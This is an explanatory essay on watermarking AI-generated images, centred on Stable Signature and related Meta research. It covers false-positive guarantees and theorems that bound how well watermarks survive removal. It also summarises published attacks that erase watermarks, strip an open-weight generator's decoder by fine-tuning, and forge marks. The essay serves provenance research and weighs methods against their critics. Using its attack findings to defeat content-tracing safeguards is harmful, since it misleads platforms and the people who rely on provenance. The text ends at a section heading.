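# What Hervé Jégou's watermarking program implies for tracing AI-generated media

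## Jégou's watermarking work at Meta and the case against it

Tracing AI-generated media means determining whether an AI model made a picture or recording already in circulation, and sometimes which model or which customer's copy of it. People are bad at doing this by eye. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, cites a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which participants told real faces from synthetic ones with 48.2% accuracy, slightly worse than chance. Tracing therefore depends on software, and on the media containing a signal that the software can detect.

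Hervé Jégou, a computer-vision researcher at Meta, co-authored four papers between 2020 and 2023 on planting a traceable signal in advance. The best known, Stable Signature, alters an image generator so that every picture it produces carries a watermark, a hidden signal that encodes a string of bits called the signature. A neural network called the extractor reads the signature back out. Other researchers have since attacked this approach in several ways, and some work on tracing media without watermarks.

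### Four ways to trace a file

Passive detection is the only option when a generator's owner won't cooperate, because it relies on traces that generation leaves in the image. These include shadows and perspective that no physical scene would produce, or odd patterns in the image's frequencies. But the traces differ between generators and tend to fade as generators improve. Fernandez describes a leading detector whose accuracy fell to chance once the generated images were compressed as JPEGs. Every real photograph in its training set was a JPEG, so it had apparently learned to identify real photographs by their file format.

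False alarms are the other problem. In 2023, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues reported in *The Stable Signature* that the best passive detector they knew of caught 50% of generated images and wrongly flagged about one in 100 real ones. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, that error rate would produce about ten million wrong flags daily, assuming nearly all the uploads are real.

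A signed provenance record is metadata stating who or what made a file, and when. The maker signs it with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The record also contains a hash, a short digest computed from the file's bits, which no longer matches if the file is changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes one standard for these records. The generator's owner has to build signing into the product and guard the key, and every editing program and platform that later handles the file has to keep the record attached. A record is extremely hard to forge without the key, but it is easily lost because screenshots and re-uploads often drop metadata. Fernandez cites a 2018 study by Imatag, a company that sells watermarking, which found copyright metadata on only 3% of images online. On this view, signed records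 suit a photographer who wants to prove that a picture is real, but they are much less useful for finding AI images online.

With a fingerprint database, the generator's owner stores a compact numerical summary, or fingerprint, of each file the generator produces. Someone with a suspicious image can compute its fingerprint and search the database for a near match. The method doesn't alter the file, so there is no watermark to remove. But editing a file changes its fingerprint, and a search over billions of fingerprints has to be approximate, so the system makes errors, especially when someone is trying to fool it. The owner also has to see every output, which rules the method out for open-weight models, since anyone can download them and run them on their own machine.

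A watermark is part of the pixels or sound, so it travels with the file. A separate program adds a post-hoc watermark after the media is made. This works on any media, including photographs, and the owner only has to run the program on each output. But with an open-weight model, the user decides whether to run it. The original open release of Stable Diffusion included a post-hoc watermark. Fernandez and colleagues point out that users could remove it by commenting out one line of source code.

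A built-in watermark comes from the generator's own weights, so whoever runs the model has no separate watermarking step to skip. The owner has to alter the model before releasing it, then keep the extractor and a list of who received which signature. Some methods, such as Tree-Ring, add a watermark during generation without changing the weights. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so whoever runs the model can leave it out.

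### From marked training data to marked generators

Jégou worked on compression and search before watermarking. His former homepage, *Hervé Jégou*, lists a 2005 PhD from the University of Rennes on error-resilient compression and a permanent post from 2006 at Inria, the French computer-science institute, where he worked on finding images in collections of millions or billions. According to the press release in which the Paris research lab Kyutai (2023) introduced its team, he joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR) when its Paris laboratory opened in 2015, became its director, and founded Faiss, a very widely used library for searching vectors. Fingerprint databases use this kind of search, so he knew their limits firsthand.

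The line of work starts with training data. In 2019 Jégou, Alexandre Sablayrolles, Matthijs Douze and others published a paper on membership inference, a passive way of guessing from a finished model whether a given image was in its training set. *Radioactive data* (2020), by the same three researchers and Cordelia Schmid, lists that paper among the techniques too weak to count as evidence and proposes marking the data before training instead.

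The marking changes an image's features, the list of numbers a neural network uses to describe it. For each class of images, the owner picks a secret random direction $u$ in feature space and imperceptibly changes the pixels to shift the features in that direction. Training a classifier on those images shifts its weights $w$ toward $u$ as well. To test a suspect model, the owner measures the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $w$. If the model wasn't trained on the marked images, $u$ is random relative to $w$, so in $d$ dimensions the cosine has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. A much larger cosine gives a small p-value, the probability of getting a value at least that high by chance. If the owner can't inspect the weights, they can check whether the model makes smaller errors on the marked images than on clean copies. If it does, it was probably trained on the marked images.

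Sablayrolles and colleagues got p-values below $10^{-4}$ with only 1% of the training images marked, and the classifier's accuracy changed by about 0.1 points. They also noted that ordinary watermarks would fail here, since training discards whatever doesn't help the classification. The 2020 paper doesn't cover generated images, but later work kept its method of shifting an image slightly toward a secret key and reporting detection as a probability.

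*Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2022), by Pierre Fernandez, Sablayrolles, Teddy Furon, Jégou and Douze, applied the approach to single images. The method takes a fixed network trained without labels and adjusts an image's pixels step by step until the network's internal description of the image encodes a message. It handles any resolution, and the user can trade message length and robustness against image quality. Each image needs its own optimization, which took 0.45 seconds in a later comparison by Fernandez and colleagues, against 0.11 seconds for HiDDeN, which uses a trained encoder.

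*Active Image Indexing* (2022), by Fernandez, Douze, Jégou and Furon, used the same pixel adjustments with fingerprint databases. The platform alters each picture slightly before release so that a later search finds copies more reliably. The method combines fingerprinting and watermarking, but it still needs the database.

Stable Signature followed in March 2023, with Guillaume Couairon joining Fernandez, Jégou, Douze and Furon. The two 2022 methods alter finished images, but this one retrains the latent decoder, the last part of many image generators, which turns a compressed representation into pixels. A model's owner can give each customer a copy with a different signature and later trace an image to the customer whose copy made it.

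### Whose program is it?

"Jégou's program" is shorthand for a group's work. He is first author of none of the four papers. He and Douze are the only people on all of them, and Fernandez, whose thesis Furon, Douze and Jégou supervised, led the last three. Meta's *Stable Signature* (2023), the October post announcing the method, credited the work to Douze and Fernandez and acknowledged contributions from Couairon, Furon and Jégou. In his thesis, Fernandez thanks Jégou for an "ability to identify research directions that shape the field and society", which suggests that Jégou set the direction of the work.

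Six weeks after that announcement, on November 17, 2023, Jégou appeared on stage as a member of Kyutai, a new nonprofit lab for open AI research. He is often called a co-founder, but sources differ on this. In the press release, only the funders Xavier Niel, Rodolphe Saadé and Eric Schmidt have that title, and Jégou is listed on the scientific team. A Kyutai launch post, however, is written on behalf of "six AI researchers" starting the lab together. Fernandez recalls that Jégou left Meta "midway through my PhD".

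He has since returned to Meta. He was credited on Kyutai's speech model Moshi in October 2024, and *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025), first posted in September 2025, lists him at Meta FAIR, so he probably returned between those dates. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) still listed him there in February 2026. The first paper is about memory in language models, the second is about how vision models represent images, and neither concerns watermarks.

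In fact his publication record, as the bibliography page *Hervé Jégou* gives it, contains no watermarking paper after Stable Signature. Meta's later tools, among them AudioSeal, Video Seal, Pixel Seal and Dist Seal, therefore don't carry his name. Meta now groups its watermarking research under the label Meta Seal, with open weights and the permissive MIT license. The suite covers:

- post-hoc tools for images, video, audio and text, including Watermark Anything, which can put several separate marks in one picture;
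- tools that mark media during generation, where Stable Signature itself sits beside Dist Seal, which trains a watermark into an open model's weights;
- marks for training data and benchmarks, descendants of the 2020 idea;
- attack research, including a tool for forging watermarks.

### What the papers commit to

Jégou's position has to be inferred from these co-authored papers, of which the 2023 one is the clearest. Fernandez and colleagues write that their method "merges watermarking into the generation process itself". They do this mainly for security, because a watermark added after generation is trivial to switch off in a leaked or open model. A built-in watermark also adds no processing time per image. Meta adds in its post that popular ways of customizing a model, such as DreamBooth, don't change the decoder, so the watermark stays in place. Meta also concedes that the method doesn't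 extend to generators without a latent decoder and "may not be future proof".

The second commitment is to limit false alarms. The owner should catch generated images "while controlling the probability of flagging a natural image", which in practice means first choosing a tolerable false positive rate, then calculating the detection threshold from it. This applies the p-value approach of 2020 to pictures. It is also the group's main argument against passive detection, whose error rates come only from trials on sample images.

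Third, the work is open. The group published its code and hoped others would adopt similar methods "before making their models publicly available". Meta's post makes the motive more explicit, citing an estimate that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. A watermark that works only on a company's own servers would miss all of those images.

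The paper stresses keeping the watermark extractor private, because anyone who gets hold of it can use it to erase watermarks or copy them onto other images. A company can therefore publish the method and the marked generator, but it can't safely publish the extractor that reads its own signatures. Outsiders who want to check an image have to go through the owner.

### What the critics say

The first objection is that anyone who wants to remove a watermark can. Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues make the most general version of this argument in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They assume an attacker can judge whether an output is still good and can make small random changes that usually keep it good. By repeating such changes, they argue, the attacker will eventually remove any watermark without ruining the output. The older work on training data has also been attacked. *Mendata* (2023),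 a method for purifying manipulated training sets, uses *Radioactive data* as its example of a tracing mark to defeat.

An attacker can also forge a watermark by putting a company's mark on a picture its generator never made. A genuine photograph can then test as AI-generated, or an innocent customer can be blamed for someone else's image. Mehrdad Saberi, Soheil Feizi and colleagues argue in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) that watermarks are open to such spoofing as well as to removal. Fernandez's thesis cites the same paper for its criticism of passive detectors. Meta evidently takes the threat seriously, since its own suite includes a forging tool, WMForger, that works without access to the extractor.

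A third group attacks the generator. In their 2024 paper *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Yuepeng Hu, Neil Gong and colleagues claim that someone with an open-weight model can fine-tune the decoder again until its pictures no longer carry the signature. Stripping the model this way matters more than removing the watermark from one picture, because one person can do it once and share the clean model with everybody. It also undermines the main reason for building the watermark into the model. Fernandez and colleagues had tried a version of the attack and reported that image quality suffered before the signature went away, so the two papers disagree on a point that experiments can settle.

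The last objection is that a watermark identifies only media from generators whose owners chose to add one, and people planning to deceive can pick a different generator. Forensic researchers such as Hany Farid, who looks for impossible lighting and perspective, and Riccardo Corvi, whose detector was the passive baseline for Stable Signature, work on unmarked images. The C2PA lets honest makers prove where a file came from, so viewers can ask for proof of origin without needing every generator to mark its output. Besides the exact hash, its standard lets a record include a "soft binding", a fingerprint of the content that helps match an edited file to its original record.

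## Theory: what the false-positive guarantee covers and what it leaves out

The calculated limit on false positives comes from an argument about coin flips. The extractor reads $k$ bits from an image, and the generator's owner counts how many match the signature. If that count, $M$, reaches a threshold $\tau$, the owner flags the image. The threshold is below $k$ because cropping or compressing an image garbles some bits, so requiring a perfect match would miss many edited images.

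An ordinary photograph also yields $k$ bits, since the extractor always outputs something. Fernandez and colleagues assume that each of these bits matches the signature with probability 1/2, independently of the others. $M$ then behaves like the number of heads in $k$ fair coin flips, which follows the binomial distribution, and the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = P(M \ge \tau) = \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{i=\tau}^{k}\binom{k}{i}.$$

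Stable Signature uses $k = 48$. There are about 281 trillion strings of 48 bits, and about 88 million of them differ from a given signature in seven places or fewer. Setting $\tau = 41$ therefore gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 10 million. At $\tau = 40$ the rate would be 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate under one in a million.

Tracing an image to a customer takes more comparisons. If $N$ customers each have a copy with its own signature, an unrelated photograph gets $N$ chances to match one of them by luck:

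$$\text{FPR}(\tau, N) = 1 - (1 - \text{FPR}(\tau))^N \approx N \cdot \text{FPR}(\tau).$$

The owner has to raise the threshold to compensate, which leaves less room for damage to the image.

| Signatures compared | Threshold $\tau$ | Wrong bits allowed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 7 | 3 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 41 | 7 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4 | 8 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 46 | 2 | 4 in 10 million |

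At about 280 million customers, even a perfect 48-bit match no longer meets the one-in-a-million target. Longer signatures help a lot. In a 256-bit example from *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance* (Fernandez, 2026), the one-in-a-million threshold for a single signature is roughly 166 matches, so the extractor can misread 35% of the bits, compared with 15% for a 48-bit signature. But more bits have to share the same picture, which makes each one harder to hide and read.

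### Why one in a million

At a false positive rate of one in a million, a watermark detector would wrongly flag 1,000 out of a billion images from other sources, while the passive detector in the 2023 comparison would wrongly flag 10 million. That passive detector dates from 2022, so the comparison doesn't describe passive detection today.

The false positive rate matters more when the target images are rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 out of a billion uploads come from the generator in question. A watermark test that detects 90% of them, with a one-in-a-million false positive rate, gives 90,000 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so 99% of its flags are right. A passive detector with the 2023 figures (50% caught, 1% wrongly flagged) gives 50,000 correct flags and 10 million wrong ones. Only about one in 200 of its flags is right, so a moderator could hardly act on one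 without other evidence.

### The assumption about ordinary images

The false-positive guarantee depends on the bits from ordinary images behaving like fair, independent coin flips, and at first they didn't. Fernandez and colleagues found one output bit that was 1 on about 95% of ordinary images, so any signature with a 1 in that position would almost always match those images at that bit. Correlated bits cause a similar problem, because one chance match makes others more likely.

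Their fix was to whiten the extractor's output, meaning to remove the bias and the correlations with a final linear layer. They ran the trained extractor on 10,000 ordinary images and calculated the mean $\mu$ of its raw outputs and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^T$. The added layer turns each raw output $z$ into

$$\Lambda^{-1/2} U^T (z - \mu).$$

Subtracting $\mu$ centers the outputs on zero, $U^T$ rotates them into uncorrelated directions, and $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ gives them equal variance. The sign of each resulting number determines one bit.

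Whitening makes the bits behave almost, but not exactly, like independent fair coin flips. Uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other, and a number that averages zero needn't be positive half the time. In a check on 5,000 unmarked images, the most biased bit after whitening was 1 in 68% of cases, while the most biased bit among simulated fair coins reached only 52%. The far tail of the binomial is very sensitive to bias and dependence. In an extreme case where each of the 48 bits independently matched a signature with probability 0.68, the false positive rate at $\tau = 41$ would be about one in 200. Nothing in the paper suggests that all the bits are nearly that biased, but this sensitivity is a reason to check the formula against real images.

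Fernandez and colleagues checked the calculated false-positive rate by comparing 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, with ten random signatures. The measured and calculated rates agreed closely, and below one in a million the measured rate was slightly lower, so the calculation erred toward overstating false positives. But 14 million comparisons are too few to measure rates much below one in 10 million, so the paper's results at one in a billion rely on calculation alone. ImageNet is also mostly photographs of objects and animals, so a platform full of screenshots and scanned documents would have reason to run its own check.

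One version of the guarantee needs no assumption about images. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines the false positive rate as a probability over the random choice of secret key. Here the key is the signature. If the owner picks it by flipping fair coins, then $M$ is exactly binomial for any one unrelated image, however biased the extractor is. A passive detector has no key to randomize, so it can't offer this guarantee.

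An owner picks one signature and uses it on billions of images, so a low false-positive rate averaged over signatures doesn't guarantee a low rate for that owner. Suppose the extractor gave the same 48 bits for every unwatermarked image. Almost every signature would be far from that string and flag none of these images, but a very unlucky one would flag all of them. Whitening makes such cases less likely, and an owner can reduce the risk further by testing the chosen signature on ordinary uploads before relying on it.

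### What finding no watermark means

The false positive rate covers only chance matches on images from other sources. It doesn't cover marked images that the extractor fails to read, or AI images from generators that add no watermark. Either could be the reason a test finds nothing.

In a set of 1,000 images, again with invented figures, 300 are AI-made (30%), 120 of those carry a watermark (40%), and the extractor detects 108 of the watermarks (90%). That leaves 892 images with no detected watermark, of which 192 are AI-made. An image with no detected watermark therefore has about a 22% chance of being AI-made, down from 30% before the check.

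A better extractor would hardly change this. If it read every watermark, the figure would be 20%. If every generator added a watermark and the extractor still read 90% of them, the figure would fall to 4%. The value of a negative result therefore depends mainly on how many generators add watermarks, which no improvement to Stable Signature can change.

The calculation also excludes forgery, because a forged watermark doesn't match by chance. If someone had forged watermarks on one in 1,000 of the 700 real images, forgery would cause over 3,000 times as many wrong flags as chance. A flag would still be good evidence that the watermark is there, but weaker evidence that the generator made the picture.

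The guarantee also leaves a gap when customers combine their copies of a generator. Fernandez and colleagues averaged the weights of two copies and found that the extractor still read the bits on which the two signatures agreed, but returned random values for the rest. Two random 48-bit signatures agree on about 24 bits, so an image from the combined model would match each customer on about 36 bits, too few to identify either of them. The researchers suggest assigning signatures with codes from the literature on tracing pirated films, which are designed with such collusion in mind.

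### Robustness and security

Watermarking researchers distinguish robustness from security, and much of the disagreement about removal comes from confusing the two. Fernandez's 2026 talk uses definitions from a 2005 paper by Cayre and colleagues. A robust watermark survives ordinary processing such as compression, filtering or cropping, while a secure one prevents unauthorized people from removing, reading or writing the hidden message. A watermark can be robust but completely insecure. Fernandez calls attacks "extremely easy" for someone who knows the extractor, and hard but not impossible for someone who knows nothing about it.

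*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) takes a similar view, that determined attackers can weaken watermarks but the marks persist through standard editing. That robustness may be enough for a platform that wants to label images posted by people who aren't hiding anything, but it isn't enough for one that wants to catch a propagandist, which is the case the impossibility theorems address.

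### The impossibility theorems

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge the quality of an output and make random changes to it. They assume that each change preserves quality with at least some fixed probability $\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$, and that enough changes can turn any good output into any other.

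If the false positive rate is $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, the attacker succeeds with probability about $(1 - \epsilon_{\text{pos}})/2$, and a stronger version of the theorem raises that probability to nearly $1 - \epsilon_{\text{pos}}$. The number of changes the attacker tries grows in proportion to $t_{\max}/\epsilon_{\text{pert}}$, where the mixing time $t_{\max}$ is the number of steps after which the result no longer depends on the starting point.

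The proof uses the watermark's low false positive rate to show that an attacker can remove it. After enough changes, the output is unrelated to the original, and the attacker never used the secret key, so by definition the detector flags the output with probability at most $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$. This holds even if the extractor is private or the watermark is built into the model's weights.

The theorem's weak points are its assumptions. It doesn't specify the mixing time, which could be far too long for any real attacker. Its definition of a successful attack also requires only that the result answer the prompt equally well, even if it's a different picture. That's enough for a student who needs any decent essay, but someone faking a photograph of a particular politician at a particular meeting has to preserve much more, which leaves fewer changes to choose from.

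Two other results replace the long series of changes with one round of added noise followed by cleanup with an image model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, assume that the watermark moves the image by at most a distance $\Delta$, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise and $L$ a factor for how much the model's internal representation stretches or shrinks the watermark. If a detector has false positive rate $\epsilon_1$, the share of marked images it misses after this treatment is at least

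$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1 - \epsilon_1) - \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds for every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The false-positive guarantee survives the attack, but the detector misses marked images, and the formula's minimum miss rate rises as the allowed false positive rate falls. When the watermark and the noise are equally strong ($L\Delta/\sigma = 1$), a detector with a 1% false positive rate misses at least 91% of marked images, and one with a one-in-a-million rate misses at least 99.99%. When the watermark is five times as strong as the noise, these minimums drop to 0.4% and 40%.

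Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, prove a similar bound on the sum of the two error rates, using the distance between the populations of marked and unmarked images. If that distance, suitably scaled, equals the noise, the error rates add up to at least 62%, compared with 100% for a detector that flags nothing. For watermarks that change images a lot, the bound drops toward zero and rules out little. They conclude that a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible".

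Both results therefore depend on the watermark being subtle. Zhao and colleagues suggest watermarks that alter an image's content, such as Tree-Ring, as a possible way out, because these don't keep the pixel change small. Stable Signature falls between these and the subtlest watermarks. Its images differ from those of the unmarked generator by a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels, while the post-hoc example in Fernandez's talk targets about 48, where higher means less visible. That 18-decibel gap makes the pixel changes about eight times smaller, so an attacker would need an eighth of the noise to get the same guarantee, all else equal. Meta's newer tools make watermarks less visible, so the theorem applies to them more strongly.

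An attacker who removes a watermark also has to leave a usable picture. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a model can clean up a noisy copy of the unmarked original, it can do nearly as well with a noisy copy of the marked image. They don't prove that it can clean up an image however much noise is added, so a stronger watermark, which takes more noise to remove, may still force the attacker to accept a worse image.

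Passive detection has limits too. Saberi and colleagues also prove that a passive detector which tolerates noise must lose accuracy as fake images come to resemble real ones. They measure accuracy as the chance that the detector ranks a random fake above a random real image. If the detector's decision changes on noisy copies at most 1% of the time, and fake and real images become statistically identical, that chance is at most about 51.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A watermark's owner can at least make it stronger, while someone relying on passive detection has to work with whatever differences the generator's developers haven't yet removed.

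### Replies and newer theory

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to Zhang and colleagues, and tested their assumptions on three text watermarks. In all 4,555 tests, language models could still identify which of two starting texts an edited text came from after up to 1,000 edits, so the edits clearly hadn't erased the link to the starting text. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% once people had rejected the damaged texts.

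This is good evidence that the attack is harder than the theorem suggests, at least for text. But full mixing is sufficient for removal, not necessary, and some of these stories lost their watermark while keeping their plot. Zhang and colleagues also expected automated judges to improve as models did. The reply also doesn't address the theorems about noise, which don't need mixing or a judge.

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, drop the assumptions about judges and mixing and count damaged bits instead. They prove that no detector can both ignore unrelated content and recognize marked content once an attacker can change slightly more than half of the encoded bits. This is because replacing every bit with a random one changes half of them on average and leaves a string with no trace of the key. The limit is tight, since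 they construct codes that survive any smaller fraction of random, independent changes. Stable Signature tolerates changes to only 15% of the bits, so there is room for better codes. The proof does not establish how hard it is to damage half the bits. For one recent image watermark, an ordinary crop and resize was enough.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves that no watermark can combine reliable detection, no false alarms, perfect robustness and undetectability, meaning that nobody without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones. The theorem no longer applies if any one of these requirements is relaxed slightly. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) argues that an ideal diffusion model would erase all information about the message when it regenerates an image, though real models aren't ideal. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of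 Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) covers attackers who regenerate an image with the same generator that made it, which is the most important case for open-weight models. Its analysis of repeated regeneration uses a simplified one-dimensional Gaussian model, so it doesn't give error rates for real pictures.

The theorem on forging is more hopeful, though conditional. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a watermark that anyone could check but only the key holder could create. It hides a cryptographic signature in the image, along with a short digest of the content that stays the same under ordinary edits. This would remove the need to keep the extractor private, which Fernandez still lists as an open problem. But the digest would have to withstand deliberate attacks, and the watermark would have to be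 large enough to hold both the digest and the signature. Stable Signature carries 48 bits, while common cryptographic signatures alone take several hundred.

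## Experiments: how watermarks survive editing, removal, stripping and forging

The effort an attack takes and the quality of the picture afterwards depend on how the owner made the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues make theirs in two stages. They first train the extractor alongside an encoder, a network that hides random 48-bit messages in ordinary pictures. During training, they crop, compress or otherwise distort each marked picture before the extractor reads it, so the extractor learns to recover messages from damaged pictures. They then discard the encoder. Since nobody will look at its pictures, they can leave out the parts of the training that keep a watermark hard to see, which allows a longer message.

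The second stage fine-tunes the latent decoder to produce one fixed signature. A training picture goes through the generator's autoencoder, the pair of networks that compresses a picture and restores it, and the extractor reads 48 bits from the restored version. Fine-tuning minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda \mathcal{L}_i.$$

The message loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ grows as the bits differ more from the signature. The image loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ grows as the picture looks less like the original decoder's output, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. This stage takes 100 steps, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one GPU, so it is practical for an owner to give every customer a separate signature. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.8 brought the pictures closer to the originals but cut bit accuracy after heavy editing from 95% to 85%.

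The decoder's fine-tuning doesn't include edited pictures, so all the robustness comes from the extractor. In a smaller test with 16-bit messages, an extractor trained without JPEG compression read 50% of the bits correctly after strong compression, which is no better than guessing. One trained on compressed pictures read 90% correctly. Cropping required no such training, but an owner can't count on the watermark surviving an edit that was left out of training.

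### Ordinary editing

The main test used a text-to-image model that Meta had trained on licensed pictures. Fernandez and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of ten signatures and set the false positive rate at one in a billion, which requires 44 of the 48 bits to match. They detected 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their size, and 65% of images that had all been cropped to half, brightened and JPEG-compressed.

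That last figure is low even though the extractor still read 92% of the bits correctly after the combined edits. This is about 44 out of 48, right at the threshold, so losing one or two more bits can make an image fail.

The researchers made 1,000 copies of the model and added unused signatures to bring the total to 100,000, which set the threshold at 46 bits. They identified the right customer for 98% of unedited images and 40% of images with the combined edits, and never accused the wrong one. They argue that a 40% rate may still deter misuse, since a customer who posts three images would be caught about 80% of the time. That estimate assumes the three attempts are independent, which is doubtful if the customer edits every image the same way.

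The watermark did worst when the generator changed only part of a real photograph. With 27% of the picture replaced on average, bit accuracy was 89% without further editing and 76% after a crop. That 76% average is about 36 bits, well short of any threshold above. This gap is important because altering one detail of a genuine photograph is an obvious way to deceive people.

Building the watermark into the generator also didn't make it more robust. After the combined edits, Stable Signature kept 92% bit accuracy, while HiDDeN, the post-hoc method from which the group adapted its extractor, kept 98%. But HiDDeN's bits weren't independent, so the calculated false positive rate didn't apply to it.

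### Removing the watermark from one picture

An attacker who has only the finished picture can try to remove the signature by running the picture through a neural compression network. When Fernandez and colleagues tried this with networks unrelated to the generator, bit accuracy fell close to 50% only when the distortion was strong, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio below 26 decibels.

The generator's original, unmarked autoencoder worked much better. It erased the signature while changing pictures about as much as the watermark itself does (a PSNR above 29 decibels, compared with about 30). This takes one pass through a network that runs on ordinary hardware. Fernandez and colleagues call access to this autoencoder a strong assumption, because the owner doesn't have to publish it. But in their own experiments, the original was a public autoencoder that open-source generators also use. Anyone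 who adds a watermark to a model already in circulation has the same problem, because attackers can already get the unmarked version.

An attacker who has the extractor can optimize each image directly against it, which erases the signature with less distortion. The researchers also found that customers who combine finished images blur their signatures, just as customers who average their models do.

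### Stripping the generator

In the 2023 stripping test, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked decoder again without training it to embed the signature. The fine-tuning damaged the pictures before it erased the signature.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, got a very different result. They used 4,000 ordinary images to alter the decoder in a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight generator, that had a Stable Signature watermark in its decoder. They repeated this with three public image collections, and each time more than 94% of the pictures from the altered decoder evaded detection.

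The results disagree because one attack was better than the other. The earlier test minimized only pixel-by-pixel error, which tends to blur fine detail, and Hu and colleagues also got blurry pictures when they reran it. Their own attack also trained for visual quality. Its pictures differed from the marked generator's by about 29.5 decibels, roughly the difference the watermark itself makes. The 2023 result holds for the attack it tested, but it doesn't show that the watermark would survive better ones.

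How long stripping takes depends on whether the attacker has the generator's encoder, the half of the autoencoder that compresses pictures. With the encoder, stripping took about 14 minutes on one GPU. Without it, stripping took about six days, or roughly a day and a half on four GPUs. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so the shorter time applies to that model. An owner could withhold the encoder, but users would lose features such as editing an existing picture, and six days of computing is still a small obstacle when only one person needs to do it once.

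Hu and colleagues also timed an attack that uses the extractor to remove watermarks from pictures one at a time. It took about 11 minutes per picture, so stripping takes less total time from the second picture onward if the attacker has the encoder, and after about 800 pictures otherwise.

This result comes from only 100 prompts. The detector flagged a picture when about 77% of its bits matched, for a false positive rate of around one in 10,000. A stricter threshold would have missed even more watermarked pictures, so this choice didn't favor the attack. Bit accuracy fell below 66% but not necessarily to the 50% expected by chance, so a faint trace of the signature may remain. Someone with many pictures from one source could perhaps pool them to find it, but neither group tried.

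Passive detection doesn't need a signature, so it might still work on pictures from a stripped model, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that.

### DistSeal and the choice of where to put the watermark

Meta's group returned to the problem in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026). They wanted a watermark that "cannot be disabled even in the case of open-source models". Their method, DistSeal, first trains a network to watermark the generator's compressed representation of a picture instead of its pixels, then fine-tunes part of the generator to imitate the marked results.

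This second stage can target the latent decoder, as in Stable Signature, or the diffusion model that creates the compressed representation. With 64-bit signatures, both gave high bit accuracy:

| Location of the watermark | Average bit accuracy across edits | After combined edits | Admitted weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent decoder | 96.8% | 91.3% | A user can replace the decoder |
| Diffusion model | 94.8% | 83.4% | Fine-tuning can erase it |

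DistSeal improves on Stable Signature mainly under heavy editing. When Rebuffi and colleagues used Stable Signature's training objective in the same generator, the best result after combined edits was 77.7%. Stable Signature trains the decoder using only the extractor's readings, while DistSeal also gives the decoder watermarked pictures to copy. Results were weaker on an autoregressive generator, which builds a picture from a sequence of discrete tokens. They averaged 90.6% with the watermark in the decoder and 89.1% with it in the token model.

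The researchers also tried to train the decoder to add a conventional watermark that changes pixels. The original post-hoc version had 97.8% bit accuracy, but a decoder trained to imitate its images reached only 51.4%, about the same as guessing. Adding strong guidance from the extractor raised this to 93.0% but noticeably worsened image quality, and accuracy after combined edits was still only 65.7%. They suspect that the decoder can't reproduce such fine pixel patterns.

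Three other pixel watermarks (CIN, TrustMark and Watermark Anything) transferred fairly well to the same decoder without help from the extractor, although they had been less robust to begin with. Almost none transferred to the autoregressive generator's decoder. Whether an owner can turn a good post-hoc watermark into a built-in one therefore depends on both the watermark and the generator.

The weakness of the diffusion-model version matters because people often fine-tune open-weight models without meaning to attack the watermark. Rebuffi and colleagues simulated this on just 50 unmarked images with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. After 2,500 steps of gentle fine-tuning, bit accuracy fell to 82% for the diffusion model and 76% for the autoregressive one. More aggressive fine-tuning lowered these figures to 70% and 65%.

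For a 64-bit signature, a one-in-a-million false positive rate requires 51 matching bits, or 80%. The gently fine-tuned diffusion model is barely above that on average, and the other three results are below it. A hobbyist who adapts the model to draw one kind of picture could remove the watermark by accident.

Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the diffusion model when a clean decoder is already public, and marking the decoder when users will often update the rest of the generator. Stable Diffusion meets both conditions, so neither choice is safe there. An owner could try to mark both parts, but Rebuffi's team tested neither that combination nor Hu and colleagues' attack on the new decoder. DistSeal makes built-in watermarks survive editing better and gives owners a second place to put them, but there's still no evidence that an open-weight model can keep its watermark when someone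 deliberately tries to remove it.

### Forging from a single picture

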